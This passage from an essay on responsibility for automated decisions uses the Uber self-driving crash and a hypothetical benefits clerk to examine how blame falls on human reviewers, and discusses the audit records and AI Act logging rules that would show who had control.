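The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that her phone had distracted her and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with their complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of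 each test car from two people to one.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, the safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The safety driver wasn't a pure case of Elish's idea, because she could have prevented the crash, at least until the last second or two. But the distribution of punishment does fit. People at Uber decided on the one-second delay, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, and took the second person out of the car, but the criminal law dealt only with the driver, who had lost attention. Uber had made her monitoring its main protection against a collision, even though people predictably lose attention when they monitor a machine that nearly always drives correctly.

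The benefits clerk could end up in the same position. If she has to process 150 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, she has three minutes for each. If a newspaper then finds a man who lost his home after a wrongful refusal, her name is on the decision. The office can truthfully report that she had the authority to override the system and had completed a course on automation bias.

### Records that show who had control

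To assign blame fairly, an investigator has to find out who could have changed the outcome, which is also roughly what the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires. Most offices don't keep the records that would show it. For the refused claim, the useful ones would be:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The clerk's own view, entered before the recommendation appears | Whether the recommendation changed her mind |
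| What was on her screen, what she opened and for how long | Whether she could have noticed the error, and whether she looked |
| Her workload that day, and what happened to clerks who overrode the system | Whether she was free to disagree |
| Earlier recommendations and decisions on the same claim | Which step settled the outcome |
| The system's version, its reward and thresholds, and who approved them | Whether the fault was in the design |
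| Results of audits and appeals, and who received them | Who knew about the problem and could have stopped it |

Suppose the system overlooked a bank statement that proved the man was entitled to the money, and the clerk approved its recommendation. Her approval would look the same in each of the following cases, but the responsibility would differ. If the statement was on her screen, she had 15 minutes and nobody discouraged overrides, the mistake is largely hers. If she had three minutes and her team leader questioned every override, most of the responsibility lies with the people who arranged her work. If the statement never reached her screen, she couldn't have caught the error, and the investigator should look to whoever built or connected the system.

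*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this kind of record "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to its effects. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. An organisation needs to show who the reviewer is, what she may decide, when she should intervene, whom she can turn to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

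The AI Act will require only part of this. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, in enough detail to trace how they functioned. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. It does not explicitly require this for benefits systems, so their logs could meet Article 12 without showing whether anyone read the file.

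Deployers must also keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many disputes. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and received its decision in June 2020, more than 19 months later. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have had none to show her by then.

Detailed records amount to close surveillance of the clerk. They can also be misleading, because once she learns that time stamps count as evidence of care, she can leave each file open for ten minutes while she does something else. A record of her own view, entered before she sees the recommendation, is harder to fake, but it adds work to every claim, so an office might require it only for a random sample and for refusals.

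The records also have to cover the managers and developers as thoroughly as the clerk. Software automatically logs every click she makes, but nobody may have written down the decision to give her three minutes per claim. If the office keeps only the click logs, an investigator will find plenty of evidence against her and hardly any against the people who set the limit.
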